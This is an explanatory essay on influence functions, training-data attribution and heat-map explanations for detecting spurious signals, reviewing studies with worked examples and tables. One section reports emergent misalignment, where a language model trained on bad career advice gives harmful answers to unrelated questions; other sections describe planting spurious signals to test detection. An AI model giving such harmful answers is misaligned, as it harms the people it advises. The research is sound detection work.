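Pasting a pattern into a photograph can show that a model reacts to it, but not how the model learned to. A model that relies on a hospital tag learned this from particular X-rays, and a reviewer with access to the training data can look for them. If the model reports pneumonia in a healthy patient, and the training images most responsible for this all have a tag in the corner, the reviewer has found both the fault and its source. Researchers call this kind of search training-data attribution, and rankings of training examples by their influence on a prediction are meant to support it.

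### Resemblance and influence

Attribution depends on how each training example changed the model, whereas a search for similar past cases returns the same cases whatever the model has learned. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared the two approaches on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They found that a training example's similarity to the test case was a poor predictor of its influence.

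One reason is that an example the model already fits well has little influence on it. In logistic regression, an example's influence is proportional to the probability the model gives to a label other than the recorded one. A training scan for which that probability is 60% has 60 times the influence of an otherwise identical scan for which it is 1%. Mislabelled and unusual examples therefore tend to rank high.

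A scan's influence also depends on the rest of the training data. If hundreds of other scans affect the model in the same way, removing one changes almost nothing, but a scan of a rare kind may be the only one keeping a parameter near its current value.

Koh and Liang show a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model processed the two images so differently. Ranking training images by pixel overlap would have counted every 7 as helping the model recognise the other 7.

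### How to estimate influence without retraining

Measuring every training example's influence directly would mean retraining the model without each one, or 10,000 times for 10,000 examples. An influence function estimates all these effects from the already trained model.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n training examples. At the minimum, the gradient (slope) of the average loss is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. Its own gradient, ∇L(z), upsets the balance, and the parameters must shift by some amount Δ to restore it. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss grows by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The new balance is

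HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹∇L(z)

To find how much the loss on a test input changes, multiply the shift by the gradient of the test loss. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z:

I = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the test loss then changes by about −I/n.

An invented model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. It scores an X-ray for pneumonia by multiplying θ by the brightness of the image's corner, which is 2 if the hospital has printed a tag there and 1 if not. The model predicts pneumonia if the score is above 0.5. The loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 for healthy. The three training images are A, which shows pneumonia and has a tag, and B and C, which show healthy patients and have no tag. The total loss is lowest when θ is 1/3, and the model then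 classifies all three images correctly.

The reviewer tests it on a healthy patient whose X-ray has a tag. The model gives a score of 0.67 and wrongly predicts pneumonia. The gradient of the test loss is 1.33, and the Hessian, here a single number, is 2.

| Training image | Score | Gradient of its loss | Influence I | Estimated change in test loss if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
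| A (tag, pneumonia) | 0.67 | −0.67 | +0.44 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| B (no tag, healthy) | 0.33 | +0.33 | −0.22 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| C (no tag, healthy) | 0.33 | +0.33 | −0.22 | +0.07 | +0.10 |

A positive influence means that extra weight on the image would increase the error, so A is harmful and removing it would reduce the error. B and C are helpful. The estimates have the right signs and order but are too small, because removing one of three images is a large change. With thousands of images, the estimates for this model would be very close.

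The reviewer must check which sign convention her software uses. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, measure the loss against the model's predicted label instead of the true one, and reverse the sign. Under their convention, A also gets a positive score, but it means that A supports the prediction of pneumonia. The reviewer can use this version without knowing the true diagnosis.

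### Why the estimates go wrong in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A logistic regression can meet this assumption. When Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 most influential examples in turn and retrained such a model, the results closely matched the estimates. A deep network's loss has many low points. Retraining the network without one example may lead to quite different parameters with a similar loss, and the change in parameters may have little to do with the missing example.

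Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking found by retraining. On a small dataset of flower measurements, a tiny network gave a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they trained the network without weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also did worse, partly because their loss has sharper curvature and the approximation holds only for very small shifts.

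The Hessian's size is a further problem. A network with 11 million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 121 trillion entries, so researchers approximate it, for example by using only the network's last layer. Basu and colleagues found that one common approximation added little error in small networks but more in deeper ones. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, even retraining gave noisy results, so they had no reliable ranking to compare the estimates with.

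The ranking can also depend on small details of the test image. The image affects the ranking only through the gradient of the test loss. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this gradient becomes more sensitive to tiny changes as the number of inputs grows. An X-ray has many inputs because each pixel is one. Researchers do not agree on which of these causes matters most. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated earlier experiments because they considered the proposed explanation unclear.

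Influence estimates are more reliable for large groups of training examples than for ranking single ones. Han and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. They removed the 10% of training examples estimated to support each prediction most, then retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. For a model that judged whether film reviews were positive, confidence fell by 6.0 points, compared with 1.7 for random removal. A reviewer can therefore have some confidence that the top thousand of 10,000 examples contributed to a prediction, but much less that the first example mattered more than the twentieth.

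### From a list to a fault

Even with a perfect ranking of the training examples, the reviewer still has to identify the fault by choosing a test input, reading the top-ranked examples, noticing a feature they share, and inferring that the model uses it.

A good choice of input is hard to make without already suspecting the fault. The tagged X-ray of a healthy patient was ideal because it separated the tag from the disease. But in a test set from the same hospitals, most tagged images do show pneumonia, so the tag usually leads to the right answer and few errors point to it. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, consider the need for a suitable set of test inputs the biggest drawback of their approach. ("Artifact" is the usual word for a spurious signal in research on language.)

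Han and colleagues could use HANS, a test set that others had built to expose a suspected fault in models that predict whether one sentence implies another. These models often seem to count shared words, so one might predict that "the doctor paid the lawyer" implies "the lawyer paid the doctor". In every HANS pair, all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, but only half of the pairs are real implications.

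For one test pair, about a secretary who encouraged a manager, the most influential training examples were unrelated to offices, but the two sentences in each used many of the same words. One example paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". Han and colleagues took this overlap as a sign that the model might be relying on shared words. They already knew of this hypothesis when they read the list. A reviewer who did not might have noticed that several of the sentences were short, or found no pattern.

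Han and colleagues measured how strongly shared words were concentrated among the most influential examples, whether supporting or opposing. In thousandths, the measure averaged 3.28 for HANS test pairs that the model classed as implications and 3.30 for those it did not, compared with 0.65 for ordinary sentence pairs. They conclude that the model detected the shared words in both kinds of HANS pair. But the measure was nearly the same whether or not the model gave the answer that shared words would suggest, so it cannot show that they decided any particular case. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so training pairs with high overlap may rank high partly because they resemble the input. Han and colleagues warn that finding a spurious signal among the top examples is not sufficient evidence that the model used it.

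The reviewer should therefore change the suspected feature and rerun the model, as with any other explanation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did this for a model that detects hate speech in tweets. They first read the training tweets that most influenced its mistakes and saw nothing odd. They then used a program to highlight the words that contributed most to those tweets' influence, which included "@", "!", "you" and "white". Hiding "white" changed the prediction for 33% of the tweets that contained it, and hiding "you" changed it for 14%, compared with 2% for a random word. A plain feature attribution had also highlighted several suspicious words and symbols, so in this case tracing the fault to the training data was helpful but not essential.

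The same combination of methods, called training-feature attribution, scored well in automatic tests on film reviews. Some reviews contain a rating such as 8/10, and the model relied partly on these numbers. When every test review contained a rating, one version put a number among its top five words for 98% of the reviews, compared with 78% for the better of two feature attribution methods.

On HANS, versions that picked training examples by similarity highlighted a shared word in 72% and 81% of cases, compared with about 40% for versions that used an influence estimate. This doesn't show that similarity is a better guide to what a model uses, because a search for training examples similar to HANS pairs would tend to find word overlap even if the model ignored it.

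### Nine graduate students

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether other people could find a spurious signal. They altered film reviews so that certain words nearly determined the label during training. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews. In others, the signal was a set of first names or the gender of the pronouns. The test reviews did not follow these patterns, so the model made mistakes on them.

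Nine graduate students with experience with similar models each did three tasks, one with each kind of explanation. They looked at ten reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words. They could also type in their own text to see what the model predicted.

| Explanation | Planted words found | Uses of the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
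| Feature attribution | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Both combined | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The ranking alone was almost useless. A score of 3.7% is equivalent to one person in the group finding two of the six planted words and everyone else finding none. These participants knew they were looking for particular words linked to positive or negative labels, which is much more than a reviewer usually knows.

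People with the ranking spent nearly as long on the task as people with feature attributions, which does not fit well with Pezeshkpour and colleagues' explanation that they mostly gave up early. They ran the model far less often, which suggests that they kept reading but found few ideas worth testing. The ranking does not show which words made a film review influential, and a review can run to hundreds of words.

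With only nine people, the combination's advantage over feature attribution could easily be due to chance. The failure of the ranking alone is clearer. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it can't show how many of the words people would have found just by trying sentences on the model. It also didn't include a sound model, so it can't show how often people would have raised a false alarm.

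### Wrong labels in digits and X-rays

Influence scores may be better suited to finding examples that are themselves wrong. A mislabelled image has a high loss, which raises its influence, and a person may spot the mistake without comparing the image with others. This matters for fairness because annotators may make more errors for some groups than for others.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, planted such errors by relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s. They trained a small network on this set, then scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. At a suitable threshold, the scores flagged nearly 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others. Given the sizes of these groups, that is about 1,100 flagged images, of which only about 40 have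 correct labels.

They repeated the experiment with chest X-rays, changing 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The relabelled X-rays again tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled ones scored high too. Jørgensen and colleagues also show the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified test image in each dataset. All ten had a wrong label for the digit, but only three did for the X-ray.

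They argue that three out of ten is still more than chance would produce, because they had changed only 20% of the labels. But they changed 20% of the positive labels, not of all labels, which would be about 10% of all images if the two classes were equally common. A random selection of ten images would then include at least three wrong labels about one time in 14. If 20% of all labels were wrong, this would happen about one time in three. The scores for the whole dataset are therefore better evidence than the displayed list.

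The weaker result for the X-rays may be due to the harder task or to the cruder calculation, which used the Hessian for only the network's last layer. Both changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some of the harmful X-rays also had odd patterns or other defects, which might interest a reviewer looking for a spurious signal.

No reviewers took part, and the researchers knew which labels they had changed. Almost anyone can spot a 9 mislabelled as a 4, but it takes a radiologist to spot a wrong diagnosis on an X-ray. The method also relies on correct labels in the test set. If the same biased annotators had labelled the test images, a model that had learned their bias would appear correct, and the method would count the mislabelled training examples as helpful.

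### Bad advice with no obvious common feature

A recent experiment on language models produced a ranking that worked, but the researchers could not interpret it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, on topics from boredom to what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second language model judged about 45% of its answers harmful.

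The researchers estimated how much each piece of advice had contributed to this behaviour. They then removed a fifth of the examples at a time and retrained the model 12 times for each selection. The rate of harmful answers fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth and rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth. Removing a random fifth hardly changed it. Models trained on only a tenth of the examples also gave more harmful answers the more influential that tenth was, and this roughly held across the whole ranking.

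This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list of training examples, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the result. The network was also far larger than those on which Basu and colleagues found estimates to be fragile. But the two tests differ, because Paulo and colleagues predicted how removing over a thousand examples would affect hundreds of answers, not how one example would affect one prediction.

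To find out what made some advice more influential, the researchers next had a language model rate each example for how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident it was, and for how vulnerable the person asking seemed. The influential examples were somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong. But when the researchers chose training examples by these ratings, the rate of harmful answers changed less than when they chose by influence. They report having no convincing hypothesis about what the influential examples have in common.

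The rankings also varied between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for bad advice about careers or education. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model, so a person cannot fully judge it by reading the examples alone.

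A developer can use such a ranking to remove examples without understanding them, though the gain here was modest. To explain what is wrong with the model, the developer needs to know what the examples have in common. A developer who already knows what bad examples look like may do better with a classifier made to recognise them. When half of the advice was good, WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with about 92% for the influence scores.

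### What practitioners ask for

Few people who work with models have used any of these methods. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, six who developed models and four who used them, mostly in health care and human resources. None had heard of training-data attribution. The developers liked the idea because they spent much of their time looking for faults in data, but one doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be very informative. A doctor who used a prediction model was curious about its training data but called looking at it a luxury there was no time for.

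*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports both the interviews and a follow-up survey of 31 developers. Each participant saw one mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model, and chose what information about the training data would best help to explain each mistake. In 64% of their choices they asked for ten examples, the most on offer, and nobody asked for fewer than three. They said they needed a group of examples to check whether their idea about the error was right.

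Participants disagreed about what makes an example relevant. In 38% of the choices, they wanted to see the examples whose removal would matter most, which is what influence functions usually estimate. In 39% they wanted those that would matter most if given more weight, and in 23% those that would matter most if given a different label. Their comments suggest that they chose based on what they already thought had gone wrong. For instance, someone who suspected too little variety in the data tended to want more examples rather than fewer.

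Participants also wanted reliable scores and assurance that a repair would not disrupt the model's other behaviour. One interviewed developer proposed combining training-data attribution with feature attribution, the combination that worked best for the nine graduate students. The survey recorded only preferences, so it does not show whether developers given ten examples would have explained the mistake correctly.

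A reviewer outside the firm that built the model has a more basic problem, because influence functions require the training data and the model's parameters. Two of the interviewed users, who worked with chatbots in human resources, did not know what data their chatbots had been trained on. The vendor could run the calculation and send the reviewer a list of influential examples, but without the data and the parameters she could not check that the list was complete.

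## When the reviewer does not know what fault to look for

The nine graduate students who searched film reviews for planted words knew that the reviews contained them. The people who studied Peekies and Stretchies chose from a list of five attributes that included colour. But a hospital reviewer given a model that reads X-rays may not have been told that a tag in the corner could be a problem. Her task is harder than the one participants faced in several well-known experiments that seem to show explanations would help her.

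### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and tested it on a deliberately bad model. They trained a logistic regression on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

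The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the model's predictions, which were correct for eight and wrong for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

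| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is good evidence because it counts students who named the feature. But no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the 13 extra students may have noticed the snow on a second look. There was also no sound model for comparison, so the fall in trust could partly reflect general suspicion. The photographs also made the fault easy to find, because both mistakes were on pictures that showed either snow without a wolf or a wolf without snow. This is probably why 12 students had mentioned the background before seeing any explanation.

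Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 242 crowdworkers and better controls. They measured how well participants could predict the model's answers instead of asking about trust. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs shown without explanations. Separate groups studied the first five with heat maps from one of six attribution methods, with heat maps unrelated to the model, or with no heat maps. By the last round, people without heat maps predicted 63% of the model's answers correctly, and people with unrelated ones 61%. Those who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of the image, reached 84%. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly.

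Nobody had told these participants about snow, so explanations can help people discover a fault they were not expecting. However, the model was wrong about half of the photographs shown, and an accurate model provides far fewer errors to use as clues.

None of the six methods helped in another task, where participants predicted when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. The location is enough when one map highlights snow and another highlights grass, but not when both highlight a fox's ears, for the same reason that highlighting could not separate a Peeky's colour from its shape. Heat maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which fits this explanation, although a comparison across three tasks can't establish the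 cause.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a real choice between models, using two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the original posts, which contained clues such as authors' names, and the other from posts with many of these clues removed. The first was more accurate on posts from the same collection (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowdworkers saw both models' explanations side by side, with up to six words highlighted in each of six posts, and most picked the model that did better on the websites. They did not need to suspect names in advance because they could compare the words highlighted for each model, which a reviewer with only one model cannot do. The experiment had no group that saw predictions alone, but choosing by accuracy on the original collection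 would have led to the wrong model.

### Dogs in front of waterfalls

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) separated two questions that the husky test had combined: whether an explanation highlights a spurious signal, and whether people who see the explanation reject the model.

To answer the first question, they trained a network on pictures in which every bird was in front of the sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network got 97% right on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. All 15 attribution methods they tried gave weight to the background, but how much depends on the standard of comparison. They scored each heat map's similarity to a reference map, with 1 for identical maps. When the reference put all the weight evenly on the background, 13 methods scored between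 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1. When the reference was the method's own map of the bare background, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

For the second question, 54 people from a university mailing list played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Most had some experience with machine learning. In the spurious version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a waterfall for Saint Bernards, and the test pictures had these backgrounds too. Participants saw four dogs at a time, with predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready for sale. The table gives median ratings, with means in brackets.

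| Heat map | Sound model | Spurious model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that people fail to identify defective models using attributions is too harsh for two of the three methods they tested. With Gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the sound model at least 1.5 points above the spurious one, and most said the spurious model's heat maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, which is the right reason to object. The researchers were disappointed that some participants still recommended the spurious model, when nearly everyone rejected a model trained on random labels. But the random-label model makes obvious mistakes, such as calling a pug a beagle, so it is easy to reject without a heat map. The conclusion does hold for Integrated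 Gradients, where people rated the spurious model slightly higher than the sound one.

The study had no group without heat maps, so the ratings may partly reflect the pictures themselves. A Saint Bernard pasted in front of a waterfall looks odd, and a tester might hesitate to approve a model after seeing several such pictures.

In the husky test and the dog test, people could see the fault, and the pictures they were shown contained it. The hospital reviewer may have neither advantage. If her own hospital doesn't print tags on its X-rays, no heat map of them can highlight one. The fault might also be a slight blur that she would not notice even with the X-ray in front of her.

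### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied these harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They point out that the earlier successes mostly involved confirming signals that somebody already knew or suspected, rather than finding faults that nobody had thought of.

The researchers used three sets of images: X-rays of hands, which a network sorted into five age groups from infancy to after puberty; X-rays of knees, graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. In the hand X-rays, the signal marked children who had not reached puberty.

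A network might not learn to use the signal, so they measured this with a spurious score. They took images that did not contain the signal and that the model did not place in the marked class j, added the signal to each one, and ran the model again:

spurious score = P(model predicts j for x with the signal, given that it does not predict j for x)

If the model puts 800 hand X-rays in age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 720 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal, or sound, if its score was below 0.10 for all three signals and every class. They therefore compared extreme cases and left out models in between, such as one that a tag sways half the time, which would be dangerous in a hospital.

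Like other flip tests, the score gives a clear answer without any explanation, but only to someone who already has the tag in mind.

### Heat maps with and without the signal

The researchers then compared heat maps from sound and spurious models. Their ideal map for a spurious model highlights only the signal.

| Measure | Heat map | Compared with | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with signal | Ideal map | The map shows the fault |
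| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without signal | Sound model, same image | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Sound model, image with signal | Spurious model, same image | The sound model looks spurious |
| False alarm, ideal map | Sound model, image with signal | Ideal map | The map highlights a signal that the model ignores |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the blinded reviewer, who has only ordinary images. All the measures use the same similarity score as the 2020 study. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

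| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
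| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Gradient measures how much a tiny change in each pixel changes the prediction. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop keeps only positive contributions as it works backwards through the network.

All four methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. With Gradient, the similarity to the ideal map is 0.65 for the spurious model and 0.56 for the sound one. For the dog photographs, the sound model scores higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A reviewer who suspects the tag therefore learns little from seeing it highlighted. A better test is to add the tag to some untagged X-rays, or cover it in tagged ones, and see whether the predictions change.

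Guided Backprop has the highest score for showing a known tag, but also the highest scores for false alarms and for giving no warning. The 2020 study suggests why, because a network's Guided Backprop maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced its upper layers with random values. A method that produces similar maps whatever the network has learned will highlight a conspicuous tag in any model.

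Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps give the blinded reviewer no sign of the tag when she has only untagged images. Their results don't clearly support this. By the paper's definition, a map gives no warning when its cause-for-concern score is high, but three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity under the rule of thumb. The spurious model's maps therefore differ from the sound model's. However, the paper doesn't compare two sound models. If their maps differ this much just because training started from different random values, the difference is no clue to a fault. In any case, a reviewer with only one model has nothing to compare it with, so the conclusion may well be right for her.

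With the blur, the methods scored about 0.2 or less even when the signal was known. This fits the idea that heat maps show where a signal is but not what it is, because a blurred background has no object to highlight. The low scores are uncertain, though, because another table that also seems to compare the blur model's maps with the ideal map gives values from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The general finding has some independent support, as Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 assessment by Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for non-visible signals.

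### Concepts and training images

The concept-based method in the study was TCAV, which stands for testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects images that show a concept, such as a hospital tag, and a program trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images by the network's internal activity. The weights v of this classifier give a direction that stands for the concept. If h is the network's internal activity for an image and f is its score for a class, the sensitivity to the concept is

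S = ∇f(h) · v

A positive value means that more of the concept would raise the score for that class.

When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as concepts, TCAV distinguished spurious models from sound ones without wrongly flagging the sound models. It could not detect the blur. To imitate a blinded reviewer, they then tested only concepts that a radiologist would think of, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between sound and spurious models. With only about six concepts, the statistical test had little power and could have missed a modest difference. But a reviewer could not have learned about a tag from finger-joint scores anyway.

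A program can also propose the concepts. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats recurring ones as candidates. In a small check, it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Training-point ranking needs a test image that contains the signal, so here too the reviewer must already suspect the tag to choose the right X-ray deliberately. With the right image, the ranking can be informative: in the 2020 study, when the test image had a planted background, 91% of the most influential training images had one too. If she picks an untagged X-ray, she has no tag to compare with the training images, even if tagged ones appear in the ranking.

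Even with the right X-ray, the list can be falsely reassuring. A common check on such rankings counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, and this count went up when the model was spurious. All the tagged training images show children before puberty, so a model that matches tags produces a list made up entirely of children in the right age group. A reviewer who doesn't notice the tags will think the model has learned to judge bone age.

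### Two hundred reviewers

These measures compare images and scores, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment. They saw its predictions alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk means that the paper reports a statistically significant difference in mean rating from people who saw predictions alone.

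| | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: spurious model | Informed: sound model | Informed: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation was effective for blinded participants and that only TCAV was effective for informed ones. This is correct if "effective" means that the typical participant rejects the spurious model. No blinded group had a median below 3, the middle of the scale, and the only group in the table with a median of 2 was the informed participants with TCAV.

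The results are more favourable when sound and spurious models are compared. Blinded participants who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median stayed at 4 for the sound model and dropped to 3 for the spurious one. A useful explanation should produce this kind of difference, although the effect is small. Participants shown influential training images gave both models a median of 3, so judging by the medians, the images made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart.

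The same comparison makes TCAV's success among informed participants less impressive. When people knew about possible signals, its median fell from 3 to 2 for the spurious model, but also from 4 to 3 for the sound one. The gap stayed at one point, as if the warning had just made everyone stricter. With predictions alone, the warning lowered the median for the sound model but not for the spurious one. If that isn't chance, a general warning could do more harm than good when people have no means of checking it.

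Medians on a five-point scale are too crude to settle any of this. If 13 of 25 people answer 4 and the other 12 answer 3, the median is 4. If one person changes from 4 to 3, the median drops to 3. A one-point gap in the table could reflect a large difference or almost none. The asterisks help a little, but they mark comparisons between explanations and predictions alone for one model at a time, not tests of whether an explanation widened the gap between sound and spurious models. Participants also gave reasons for their ratings, but the published results do not include how many of them named the signal, the kind of count that made the husky test persuasive.

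The result for influential training images has a further weakness. Influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks, so the researchers trained a simpler student model to imitate each network and calculated influence on the student instead. The student's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, which leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Participants therefore saw images chosen for their influence on the student, and poor ratings could reflect this substitution as well as the difficulty of reading a ranking.

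Dog breeds are also an unusual subject for a review, because anyone can recognize a pug. The 2020 study found that people relied mainly on the predicted labels when these were wrong, and its researchers wondered whether people would pay more attention to explanations in a field they don't know. A radiologist reviewing a bone-age model might do better than the participants because she knows what the model should look at. But she might also be so used to hospital tags that she no longer notices them. The paper presents its findings as a warning to practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as researchers or practitioners in machine learning, and 52 had no familiarity with it.

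The study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its title suggests. People who did not know what fault to look for did not reliably reject spurious models with any of these explanations, but heat maps and concept scores may have made them somewhat more doubtful of those models.

### Differences that a program can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain information about unknown signals, even if people can't see it. They used a classifier in place of a human reviewer. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes and generated explanations from all of them. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious or a sound model. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's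 accuracy on the remaining 60 models, where 50% is no better than guessing.

Behind the score is a standard result from information theory. If half the explanations come from spurious models, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations (zero bits if they have the same distribution and one bit if they never overlap), then the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach is

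loss = 1 − D

A classifier that does well proves that the explanations differ, but poor performance is weaker evidence that they don't, since a better classifier might have succeeded. The researchers report accuracy because the loss was hard to estimate.

The signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of accuracy across all three signals for two collections of shapes. "Unrelated images" contain no signal and belong to classes that the signal did not mark.

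| | dSprites: all images | dSprites: unrelated images | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier detected almost without error whether the model relied on squares, even from the heat map for a shape unrelated to the planted square, in an image that contained no square. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of this reliance in the maps. They suggest that learning a spurious signal changes how a model processes images of every class.

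They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, with good reason. When they replaced the heat maps with pure noise, the similarity scores were between 0.97 and 1.00, so a useless explanation looked much like a good one. Their classifier's score dropped to about 51%, which correctly showed that the noise contained no information. But in the earlier study, two images of random noise had a similarity of less than 0.001. The two teams presumably scaled their images differently. If so, rules of thumb such as "above 0.75 is high" don't transfer between studies.

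However, the classifier had advantages that no reviewer has. It learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labeled with the correct answer. A reviewer usually has one model and has never seen a sound version of it. The classifier could also pick up slight differences spread over thousands of pixels, whereas a person looks for a shape or a region that stands out. Its training also depended on knowing the fault in advance, because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each signal. The one that detected reliance on squares, for example, had learned from other models that relied on squares. Someone who can train 70 models to rely on hospital tags has already thought of tags as a possible fault, and could test for it more simply by adding a tag to some X-rays and rerunning the model.

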